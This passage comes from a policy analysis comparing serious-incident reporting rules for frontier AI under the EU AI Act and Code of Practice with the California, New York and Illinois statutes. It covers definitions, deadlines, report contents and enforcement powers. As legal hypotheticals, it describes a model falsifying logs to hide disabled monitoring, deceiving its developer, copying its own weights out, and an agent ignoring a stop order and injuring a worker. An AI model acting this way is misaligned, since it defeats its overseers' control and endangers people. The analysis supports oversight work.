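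The duties have applied since the Act took effect in January 2026, but the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year so that companies could learn the rules. It therefore can't impose these fines before late January 2027. During the grace period, the ministry depends on developers to decide that their models are covered and to submit their results without the threat of a fine.

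## Which incidents must be reported

The EU and the American states would treat some events differently. If a chatbot contributed to one user's death, its developer would probably have to tell the European Commission but not California. If a model secretly disabled its developer's monitoring and nobody got hurt, California would be more likely than the Commission to receive a report. Most of the difference comes from a few phrases, such as "directly or indirectly" in the EU's definition and "death or bodily injury" in the states'.

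### The EU's four harms

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms:

- someone's death or serious damage to their health
- serious disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that can't be reversed
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
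- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to make an incident reportable. The test for infrastructure is harder to meet because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A six-hour power cut to a million homes might not qualify if the operator restored everything and nobody suffered serious harm. The fundamental rights clause covers events that cause no physical damage, such as a recruitment tool rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin. None of the three state laws has a similar clause.

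Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The definition of a serious incident fits these providers awkwardly because it refers to an AI system, and they make models. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds what people need to use it, such as a chat window or a connection to a hospital's records. Another company often does this, so the model's provider may never hear what went wrong.

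According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Code of Practice requires its signatories to look for incidents by monitoring media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users, downstream developers and other third parties a clear way to report incidents to them.

The Code's list of reporting deadlines also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition doesn't mention, alongside the harms in Article 3(49). These breaches include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether someone copies them out without permission or the model copies itself out. A signatory should therefore report a serious theft of weights even if nobody gets hurt. A company outside the Code could argue that a theft isn't a serious incident until one of the four harms follows. The Commission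 might reply that losing weights worth billions is serious harm to property, but the company would still have its own copy, and the Act doesn't say whether property includes data.

Providers of the largest models have little official guidance on such questions. The European Commission (2025) explained the definition of a serious incident in draft guidance for makers of high-risk systems, but expressly left out the Article 55 duty. *EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

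Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The definition is the same, but the system's provider reports to a national market surveillance authority, which must then tell the Commission. Where other EU law already requires equivalent reports, as it does for medical devices, the provider reports only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73. An event involving a hiring tool could require two reports, one from the company that sells the tool and one from the company that made the model inside it. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed much of the high-risk regime on which it depends.

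### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 has no general category of harm. The California Legislature instead listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm resulting from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
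- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The deception clause doesn't apply to behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Two of these depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, this is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, so the final text has a lower threshold for harm to people.

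The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

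The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. If a model acting alone carried out a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no one theft would come near the threshold. A prosecutor could argue that the thefts formed one campaign and therefore one incident, but the law has no rule for deciding this.

The definition also excludes risk from information that a model provides if anyone could find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It excludes risk from lawful activity by the federal government, and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. These exclusions apply only to catastrophic risk, so the loss-of-control clause could still apply if a developer lost control of a frontier model during lawful federal work and someone was injured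 as a result.

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control" and leaves some doubt about when a catastrophic risk has materialised. Suppose an attacker uses a model's expert advice to make a nerve agent for a crowded station, but the agent disperses badly and injures only five people. There was a catastrophic risk and it harmed people, but the developer could argue that the risk would have materialised only if more than 50 people had died or been seriously injured. That reading seems closer to the wording, but it would mean the developer had no duty to report a failed chemical attack that its model had made possible.

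### What New York and Illinois changed

New York and Illinois copied both definitions almost word for word. New York's final text, Senate Bill 8828, has the same thresholds, exclusions and four kinds of incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. Its summary includes fraud among the crimes a model might commit, but the enrolled act has California's narrower phrase, "theft by false pretense".

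The differences are in the surrounding provisions:

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that triggers a report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | A determination that one has occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Incidents involving smaller foundation models | Encouraged, not required | No provision | Encouraged, not required |
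| Link to the state | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | None in the definitions |
| "Frontier developer" | Has used or intends to use enough compute | Same as California | Trains a frontier model; no "has used, or intends to use" |
| Access that doesn't count as deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same as California | Also covers access mainly for researching the model |

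The most important difference for incident reporting is that the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) refers to reasonable belief. A developer in New York can't put off reporting until its investigators are certain, so it may have to report an event that later turns out not to qualify. A Californian developer could say that it hasn't yet "discovered" an incident because it is still working out what happened, although avoiding finding out would be a legal risk.

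The Illinois change to "deploy" hardly affects which incidents must be reported, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers development, storage and use as well as deployment. It matters more for the transparency reports that developers publish at release.

### How the definitions compare

The statutes require a report only when some harm has occurred, except for the deception clause in the three states, which might require a developer to report an event that harmed nobody. In the EU, the harm can be an infringement of rights rather than a physical injury.

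The states' severity thresholds are uneven. Any bodily injury is enough under the weights and loss-of-control clauses, so a broken wrist could make an incident reportable, but property damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion. If a developer lost control of an agent and it destroyed $900 million worth of a bank's records, the event would not be a critical safety incident unless someone was injured or the deception clause applied. The EU has no dollar threshold and would probably treat the same event as serious harm to property, if property includes data.

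The EU also accepts a looser causal link. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, says indirect causation is enough under Article 3(49). For example, a model could give a doctor a wrong answer that leads the doctor to choose a harmful treatment. According to ALLAI, a signatory of the Code must report even without proof of the link if its model is "reasonably suspected" of having caused serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

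Under the state laws, a developer must report that someone accessed, altered or copied a model's weights only if this "results in" death or injury, and must report a loss of control only if it is "causing" death or injury. These words probably allow for some intermediate steps, but the connection may be very hard to trace. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in March and sells them to a gang, which uses the model in October to attack a hospital and injures a patient. Even if the developer knew about the theft in March, it would have nothing to report until the injury in October, and then only if it learned that the gang had used its model.

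A near miss doesn't become reportable under any of these statutes just because it could have caused serious harm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists near misses among the events that may require a signatory to reassess its safety framework. Signatories must also consider near misses involving their own and similar models when they identify systemic risks. The AI Office might eventually read about a near miss in a revised framework or Model Report, but the company wouldn't have to file an incident report at the time.

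The deception clause is the closest thing in state law to a near-miss rule, but its conditions exclude a lot. The model has to deceive its developer, so lying to a customer or an outside testing company might not count. It has to be subverting controls or monitoring, which excludes a model that lies about having finished its work. The clause also doesn't cover an agent that openly ignores an instruction to stop, because that isn't deception. Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer initially judges for itself.

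### Events before release

All three states cover at least some incidents that happen inside a developer's own company. The reporting form must record whether an incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model", which implies that such incidents count.

The reporting duty also covers testing, apart from evaluations designed to elicit deception. Engineers who caught a model disabling its monitoring during a test of its programming skills might have to report it, but they wouldn't if they had set up the test to see whether it would do that. The exception makes sense because developers might test less aggressively if they had to report every bad result to the state. But it also keeps some of the best evidence about deceptive models from the state, because developers are most likely to catch deception when they are looking for it.

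The law is less clear about incidents during training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and the model in the 2027 run described earlier wouldn't pass that threshold until 20 April, 50 days after training began. If an early version injured someone on 1 April, the developer could argue that it wasn't yet a frontier model. The state could point out that the law describes developers as having "initiated the training of, a frontier model", which suggests that a model can qualify before training is complete. The developer's argument isn't frivolous, but the state's reading fits the purpose of the law better.

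In the EU, a developer could cite the doubt, described earlier, about whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models as a reason not to report. But Samwald and colleagues expect signatories of the Code to manage risks during development, both before and after release. If a developer has signed the Code and plans to sell the model in Europe, reporting a serious pre-release incident would be prudent. The case for reporting is weaker if the developer never intends to sell or use the model there.

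GovAI, a research organisation, recommends that incident reporting regimes cover events during training, evaluation and internal use. In the three states, the bigger obstacle to this is the harm requirement. A developer already has to report an injury that a model causes during internal use, if the other conditions are met, but it usually doesn't have to report dangerous behaviour that happens to cause no harm.

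### Four invented cases

The table applies the definitions to four invented events. In each, the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and is already on sale in Europe and all three states.

| Event | EU AI Act alone | EU, developer has signed the Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody suffers an injury | Doubtful; depends on whether this is serious harm to property | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | No; there is no death or bodily injury |
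| During ordinary coding work, a model falsifies its developer's logs to hide that it has switched off monitoring | No; none of the four harms has followed | Probably not, but it may count as a near miss in the company's own risk reviews | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about medicines, and the user dies | Yes, if the advice directly or indirectly led to the death | Yes, even if the link is only reasonably suspected | Probably not |
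| An agent with permission to maintain a hospital's records system disables it for two days, and no patient comes to harm | Probably not, if the hospital recovers fully | Probably not, unless it amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach | No |

Under the incident clauses in California, New York and Illinois, a developer would have to report the theft of model weights only if it later resulted in an injury. Even a developer that lost its most capable model to a hostile government would otherwise have no duty under these clauses to tell the states, although data breach or securities laws might require it to tell someone.

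In the deception case, whether the developer must report depends on its own assessment of risk, and two careful companies might assess the same logs differently. If the model could have used the unmonitored period to copy itself or attack another company, the behaviour looks like evidence of increased catastrophic risk. If the model was trying to finish a harmless task faster and had little access to anything dangerous, the company could reasonably conclude that the behaviour was not evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

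The chatbot death falls outside the state definitions. Nobody stole the weights, the model didn't deceive its developer, and a chatbot that gives bad advice hasn't obviously escaped anyone's control. One death is also far below the catastrophe threshold. Even 60 similar deaths would probably not qualify, because they would be separate incidents and poor medical advice isn't one of the listed model behaviors that count toward a catastrophe. The states have other ways to deal with such a death, including lawsuits by the family.

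If, in the hospital case, doctors couldn't see a patient's allergies and gave her a drug that killed her, the EU definition would cover the death because the agent had indirectly led to it. Under the state laws, coverage would depend on whether the developer had lost control of the model. The developer would arguably have lost control if the agent kept deleting files after an operator told it to stop, but not if the agent followed a badly worded instruction, even though the harm would be the same.

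### The dispute over near misses

The first argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one would produce too many reports. Suppose a company's chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day, and one in a million comes close to causing serious harm. A duty to report every near miss would produce 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, from a single company. A small state office couldn't investigate them all, and officials might miss an important one. Companies would probably add to the number by reporting doubtful cases to avoid a penalty.

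Supporters of broader reporting can reply that companies could report urgent events individually and routine ones as monthly totals, so officials wouldn't have to treat every report the same way. Aviation provides some evidence that a large number of reports is manageable. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation staff since 1976, and it receives tens of thousands a year, mostly about events in which nobody was harmed. But that system is voluntary, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system shows that near-miss reports can be useful, but compulsory reports might be less candid.

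The burden of reporting is a weaker objection to these particular laws. Writing a report takes time from the engineers who are trying to fix the problem, and a frontier developer with little revenue has the same duty to report incidents as a very large company. But the company ought to investigate a serious near miss anyway. Samwald and colleagues argue that companies need to keep records before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice an incident. A company that already keeps such records would need fairly little extra work to write a report.

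The risk of premature disclosure is harder to dismiss. An early report may be wrong, and it may describe a weakness the company hasn't fixed, which attackers could exploit if the report leaked. All three states reduce this risk by exempting incident reports from their public records laws, but they also let officials share reports with other government bodies, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

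Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this with the EU's data breach rules, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. Safe harbours would help most with near misses, because a company that has caused no harm has little to gain from drawing attention to itself.

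The main argument on the other side is that near misses are much more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. Suppose a certain failure of controls leads to an injury once in every 100 occurrences, with each occurrence independent of the others. If developers had to report only injuries, the probability that officials would hear nothing about the first 50 failures would be:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

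Fifty failures would have about a 61% chance of producing no reports. Under a near-miss rule, officials could receive a report after the first failure and ask whether other companies had the same problem.

This argument depends on near misses having the same causes as disasters. Sometimes they do, as when a model gets out of a test through a security hole that a more dangerous model could also use, but often the causes are different. Officials would learn little about how a model might help design a pathogen from a thousand cases in which a chatbot almost gave someone harmful medical advice. A broad rule could therefore send officials many reports of common, fairly minor problems and add little knowledge of the rare catastrophes that these laws were written to prevent.

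GovAI recommends including near misses partly because of what happened in 2026. GovAI notes that the public learned about recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Nobody knows how many similar events companies kept to themselves, and a developer that discloses voluntarily also chooses which events to disclose and how much to say about them. Opponents of the recommendation could still cite the 2026 disclosures as evidence that voluntary disclosure works.

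A better compromise would list a few dangerous events and require developers to report them whether or not they caused harm. Theft of model weights is the clearest candidate, because it is rare and usually recognisable, and the developer can't undo it. Unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers would be another. Neither would produce thousands of reports, and companies would rarely have to guess what harm an event might have caused.

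The New York State Senate's text of the earlier RAISE bill defined a safety incident as any of several listed events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and the theft or escape of its weights. Companies would have argued over what counted as demonstrable evidence, but a developer whose weights were stolen could have had to report the theft before anyone was injured. New York dropped that duty when it adopted California's definition.

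## When reports are due and what they contain

A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California and 72 hours to report it to New York or Illinois. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the deadline is two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These periods start at different moments, so a shorter deadline doesn't necessarily mean an authority will hear about an incident sooner.

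### What starts each clock

In California, the 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". The legislature didn't define discovery or specify whose knowledge counts. Suppose an engineer sees alarming logs on a Monday, her manager passes them to the legal department on Wednesday, and the lawyers conclude the following Monday that the event meets the legal definition. The company could argue that the 15 days began on the second Monday, while the state could argue that they began on the first.

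The New York State Senate's text requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. It is safer to count from whichever comes first. A company will nearly always have a reasonable belief before it makes a determination, so counting from the later moment would leave the reasonable-belief deadline with almost no effect. The Illinois General Assembly avoided the question of which deadline applies by using only reasonable belief.

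If the engineer's logs were clear enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, her company's reports to New York and Illinois would be due on Thursday, four days before the lawyers reached their conclusion.

In all three states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the developer must still send New York its 72-hour report. California's wording is almost the same, so a warning to the police presumably doesn't replace the 15-day report there either. The 24-hour rule covers only physical danger, so an agent emptying bank accounts wouldn't trigger it.

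The European Union (2024) set no number of days for providers of systemic-risk models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives its signatories specific deadlines for an initial report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights
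- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights obligations

These periods start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. That could be earlier than in California, where the period starts when the company discovers the incident, because a company may know that its model was involved before it knows whether the model lost control. It could also be long after the incident, if another company built the model into a product and was slow to tell the developer. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

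A company gets eight more days to report a death than a ruined power station, so the deadlines don't follow the severity of the harm. This is probably because officials can still limit the damage from a failing power grid or a spreading cyberattack, while it may take days to find out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

For a provider that hasn't signed the Code, the only stated deadline is "without undue delay". The provider could argue that a longer period was reasonable, but the AI Office would probably compare its timing with the Code's deadlines.

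### One incident from first alert to final report

Suppose a San Francisco company sells an AI agent that runs warehouse machinery. The company used more than 10^26 operations to train the underlying model, sells the agent in the EU and all three states, and has signed the Code. On Monday 3 May 2027, at a warehouse in Antwerp, the agent ignores an order to stop and restarts a conveyor belt, which crushes a worker's arm. The three states' laws cover this as a loss of control causing bodily injury, and EU rules cover it as serious harm to a person's health.

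The table assumes the company files everything at the last permitted moment. Times are in California time, and deadlines counted in days run to the end of the last day.

| Date and time in 2027 | What happens | Who must receive a report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 3 May, 09:00 | The warehouse manager phones to report the injury and that the agent was running the belt; the Code's 15 days start | Nobody yet |
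| Tuesday 4 May, 14:00 | Logs show that the agent overrode the order and could do the same at other warehouses; the state deadlines start | Nobody yet |
| Wednesday 5 May, 14:00 | The 24-hour deadline | Police or safety agencies responsible for the other warehouses |
| Friday 7 May, 14:00 | The 72-hour deadlines | New York's DFS; Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Tuesday 18 May | The Code's deadline for an initial report | AI Office |
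| Wednesday 19 May | California's 15-day deadline | Cal OES |
| Tuesday 15 June | The Code's deadline for an interim report | AI Office |
| Thursday 1 July | The company finishes its corrective measures | Nobody yet |
| Monday 30 August | The Code's deadline for a final report | AI Office |

New York and Illinois would hear about the accident 12 days before California, where the company has its headquarters. The company might argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigators finished on 6 May, which would move California's deadline to 21 May. That would be hard to defend, because by then it would have warned the police that a critical safety incident posed an imminent risk.

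Different facts could also change the EU deadline. If the agent had overridden the order by breaking into the warehouse's control system, the event might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, in which case the company would have to report it by Saturday 8 May. If the worker died, the deadline would be 13 May, because the 10 days for reporting a death also start when the company learns that its model was involved. The Code doesn't cover a death after that deadline, such as on 16 May. The company would be wise to report such a death immediately and rely on the exception for exceptional circumstances.

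### What each report contains

The state reports can be very short. The Code asks for much more.

| Content | California and New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes | Yes | Yes, with start and end dates |
| Description | "Short and plain statement" | "Short and plain statement" | The chain of events and the model's part in it |
| Why the incident qualifies | Yes | Yes | No separate item |
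| Whether it involved internal use | Yes | On the reporting form | No separate item |
| Which model | No separate item | No separate item | Yes |
| Harm and victims | No separate item | No separate item | Yes |
| Corrective action | No | No | Yes, taken or planned |
| Recommendations for the authorities | No | No | Yes, if the company has any |
| Root cause | No | No | Yes, by the final report |
| Related patterns, such as near misses | No | No | Yes, by the final report |

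Illinois requires its reporting form to cover internal use, but the clause listing what a developer's disclosure must include leaves it out. This slight inconsistency will matter little if developers have to complete the whole form.

For the Antwerp accident, the company could meet the states' requirements with a few sentences. It would give the date, say that its agent had ignored an order to stop and injured a worker, classify this as a loss of control, and note that a customer was using the agent. Officials could learn how the company interprets "loss of control", which the statutes don't define. They wouldn't necessarily learn why the agent ignored the order or whether the company had fixed the fault.

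In the EU, the company's initial report would have to cover everything in the table except the root cause and related patterns, to the best of the company's knowledge, and note any answers it didn't yet have. The root cause analysis must cover the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that contributed to them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. For the warehouse agent, the company might find that it had rewarded the model in training for finishing tasks quickly, and that a check meant to block unauthorised restarts had a bug. Other developers could have made the same mistakes, so the root cause analysis is probably the most useful part of the report for a regulator.

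### Which laws require a follow-up

Only the Code requires further reports. A signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the company can cover them in the reports on the first one. It must keep its records for at least five years.

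The company decides, at least initially, when an incident is resolved. Declaring it resolved early ends the four-weekly updates but brings forward the deadline for the root cause analysis. A company that wanted to avoid disclosing the cause could keep the incident open and send updates with little detail for months, although the AI Office would presumably notice.

In the three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to. If the company in the example told New York on 7 May that a faulty sensor was probably to blame, then found in June that the model had deliberately ignored the order, the reporting clause wouldn't require a correction, and the agency might spend months investigating sensors.

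DFS could close this gap in New York by issuing a rule. The law firm Wiley Rein notes that DFS's rulemaking power extends to "post-critical safety incident information". Requiring a second report after 60 days, with a root cause and corrective action, would bring New York close to the EU's system.

### Reports that need no incident

California's main periodic report is the summary of catastrophic risk from internal use. Large frontier developers must send it to Cal OES every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing. In New York, a developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement. Illinois's clause is awkwardly worded but also seems to require the agency's agreement.

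California's law doesn't define "internal use", but the term seems to include ordinary work, such as engineers having a model write software. The law requires large developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively internally", and how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight while they use it. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) suggests that internal use may refer to updates or modifications to a model, but these requirements make more sense under the broader reading.

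The law also doesn't specify what a summary must contain or how long it must be, and a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. The safety framework is a partial check, because a large developer must describe in it how it assesses internal-use risks and then follow it. If the developer commits in its framework to an assessment before each new model goes into wide internal use, Cal OES should eventually receive a summary of it. Illinois won't have this check during 2027, because its framework duty starts a year after its reporting duties.

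How early regulators learn of an unreleased model from a summary depends on the reporting schedule. In the 2027 training run described earlier, the main run ends on 30 May and the developer releases the model on 1 September. If in June the developer assessed the risks of using the model internally, its summary would be due in New York by 30 July under DFS's guidance on quarterly filing. Cal OES might receive a summary at about the same time, but if the developer had chosen to report every six months, it might not arrive until after the release. Whether six months is "reasonable" is debatable, particularly for companies that release several models a year.

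Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to send its emergency agency and Attorney General a redacted copy of each annual audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

### How developers file

California has a working online portal, which Cal OES links to from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page. Developers use the portal to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES doesn't publish a count of the reports there.

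New York and Illinois must also accept incident reports from the public and give large developers a confidential way to submit their summaries. In all three states, officials must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. A customer or outside researcher who notices an incident before the developer does might therefore get no response.

The 24-hour warnings don't have a dedicated channel, so a developer has to find the right police force or safety agency itself. This could be difficult at night if its customers are in a dozen countries. A careful company would prepare a list of contacts beforehand.

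The European Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the template's fields follow the information that the Code requires. Signatories must also offer customers and other outsiders channels for reporting incidents. These channels can affect when a report is due, because a company's deadline doesn't start until it knows that its model was involved.

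### Speed and accuracy

The 72-hour deadline was one of the most contentious points in New York's negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Fast reports let officials warn other companies with the same weakness and ask for evidence before anyone overwrites it, but a company may understand very little about an incident after three days.

MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* compares New York's 72-hour deadline to those for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Large technology companies already have staff and procedures for meeting such deadlines, and China requires serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported within hours. The comparison works well for stolen model weights but less well for deception, because engineers may need weeks to work out whether a model that disabled its monitoring was deceiving them or had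 made an error. The 72 hours would start only once they had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred, so the deadline probably wouldn't force them to guess. But a company reluctant to report could delay by continuing to analyse the logs.

The 24-hour rule already covers the incidents most likely to kill or injure someone in the next few days, which weakens the case for shortening California's 15-day deadline. The 15-day deadline matters more when the continuing danger isn't physical, as with deception or an ongoing theft. Officials might also want to alert other developers quickly in these cases.

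Concern about accuracy is a weaker objection to a short deadline when the report is so short. A company can usually give a date and a plain description within 72 hours if it can correct them later. California's combination is the least convincing of the three because it gives developers 15 days to write a few sentences and requires nothing afterwards. In November 2026, a panel convened by Newsom recommended cutting this deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

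Companies would have less reason to fear a mistaken early report if they could withdraw it easily. The European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025), a draft form for high-risk systems, has a section where a provider can explain why an event turned out not to be reportable. It also states that filing a report doesn't mean concluding that its content is complete or accurate. The state laws have no equivalent, though a developer could use an amended report for the same purpose. California and Illinois ban misleading claims about catastrophic risk but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake on the third day should not count as a false statement.

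### The cost of filing several times

According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws effectively reach every major frontier developer in the world, because their models are available to users in these states. In the Antwerp example, the company would make at least eight filings to six authorities over 17 weeks, including the 24-hour warning, four filings to state offices and three to the AI Office.

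Writing the reports would cost little, because the three states ask for nearly the same information and the company could send one text to all four offices. The legal work would cost more. Lawyers have to decide when each reporting period started, check whether the event meets both the state and EU definitions, and make sure that a report from the third day doesn't appear to contradict one from the fifteenth. This expense would be a greater burden for a frontier developer with little revenue than for Google.

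According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that SB 53 makes developers spend "significant time and resources" preparing for hypothetical risks instead of addressing demonstrable harms. This objection fits safety frameworks and internal-use summaries better than incident reports, most of which are due only after someone has been harmed.

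New York and Illinois have copied California in letting developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own reporting rules, but none of the three accepts a report made to another state or to the EU. The federal standard can be a guidance document, so a voluntary standard could qualify. A developer that opts in violates state law if it then fails to meet the federal standard.

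New York requires a developer using this route to send the state copies of its federal reports when it files them. California has no such requirement, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports from that developer. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits, so developers would still have to file in Illinois if a federal law required incident reports but no audits.

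Draft EU guidance would reduce duplicate reporting for some companies that use AI, but not for developers of the largest models. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that banks and other financial firms already report major technology failures under a separate EU law. Under the draft, they would file a second report on an incident involving a high-risk AI system only if the incident infringed fundamental rights. The developer of a systemic-risk model that caused a serious incident at a bank would still have to send its own report to the AI Office.

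## Who enforces the duties and with what powers

The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its model, take the model off the market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. California and New York rely mainly on their attorneys general, who can sue a large developer that doesn't report an incident. Illinois relies more on outside auditors, who start work in 2028.

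| Power | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Attorney general, by subpoena | Attorney general, by subpoena in some cases; DFS's role depends on its rules |
| Test the model | Yes | No | Depends on DFS's rules |
| Interview staff | Only if they agree | Attorney general, by subpoena | Attorney general, by subpoena in some cases |
| Order changes to the model | Yes | Only through a court | Only through a court |
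| Restrict sales | Yes | Only through a court | Only through a court, though an unregistered large developer may not operate in the state |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, through a court |

### The Commission's powers

Suppose the company involved had decided not to report the Antwerp accident, in which a warehouse AI agent ignored an order to stop and crushed a worker's arm. A month later, a Belgian newspaper runs the story, and the AI Office wants to know what happened.

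The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to investigate whether companies are meeting their reporting duties since 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. It would probably start with informal questions. If the answers were poor, Article 91 of the AI Act would let the Commission request any document or information it needed to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a company that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer, even if the company turns out to have had no duty to report the incident under investigation.

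The Commission sent developers its first formal requests in August 2026. A company that does not answer risks a fine.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model if documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The company then has to give officials access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. In the Antwerp case, the testers could put the agent in a simulated warehouse, order it a thousand times to stop and count how often it did.

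Under Articles 91 to 93, officials can question the company about its testing and safeguards in what the Act calls a structured dialogue, but the company can choose whom to send. The articles don't let officials summon engineers for interviews. This could matter for an unreported incident, because the person who decided not to report it may never have written down why.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict sales of its model, or withdraw or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one. It can request measures against a systemic risk only if it has tested the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives in the EU. Article 93 doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the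 duty to report incidents, but this probably makes little difference in practice because the Commission can still fine a provider for breaching Article 55.

Article 101 allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A case could easily take years, so a lack of fines in the first months after August 2026 would be weak evidence of how strict the Commission intends to be.

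### California's attorney general

SB 53 doesn't authorise Cal OES to inspect a developer's records or test its models. If the office suspected that the company had hidden the Antwerp accident, it could ask the company in writing, but would then depend on the attorney general, who can subpoena documents and witnesses under older state law. California may be better placed than the Commission in this one respect, since its attorney general can make an engineer testify.

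California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes four kinds of violation: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. California's suit against OpenAI shows that the state is willing to take a frontier developer to court.

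The four violations do not include building or releasing a dangerous model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* therefore seems too generous in describing the law's catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. A company could write a weak framework and follow it faithfully without breaking any rule that carries a penalty, as long as it also published its documents, told the truth and reported its incidents.

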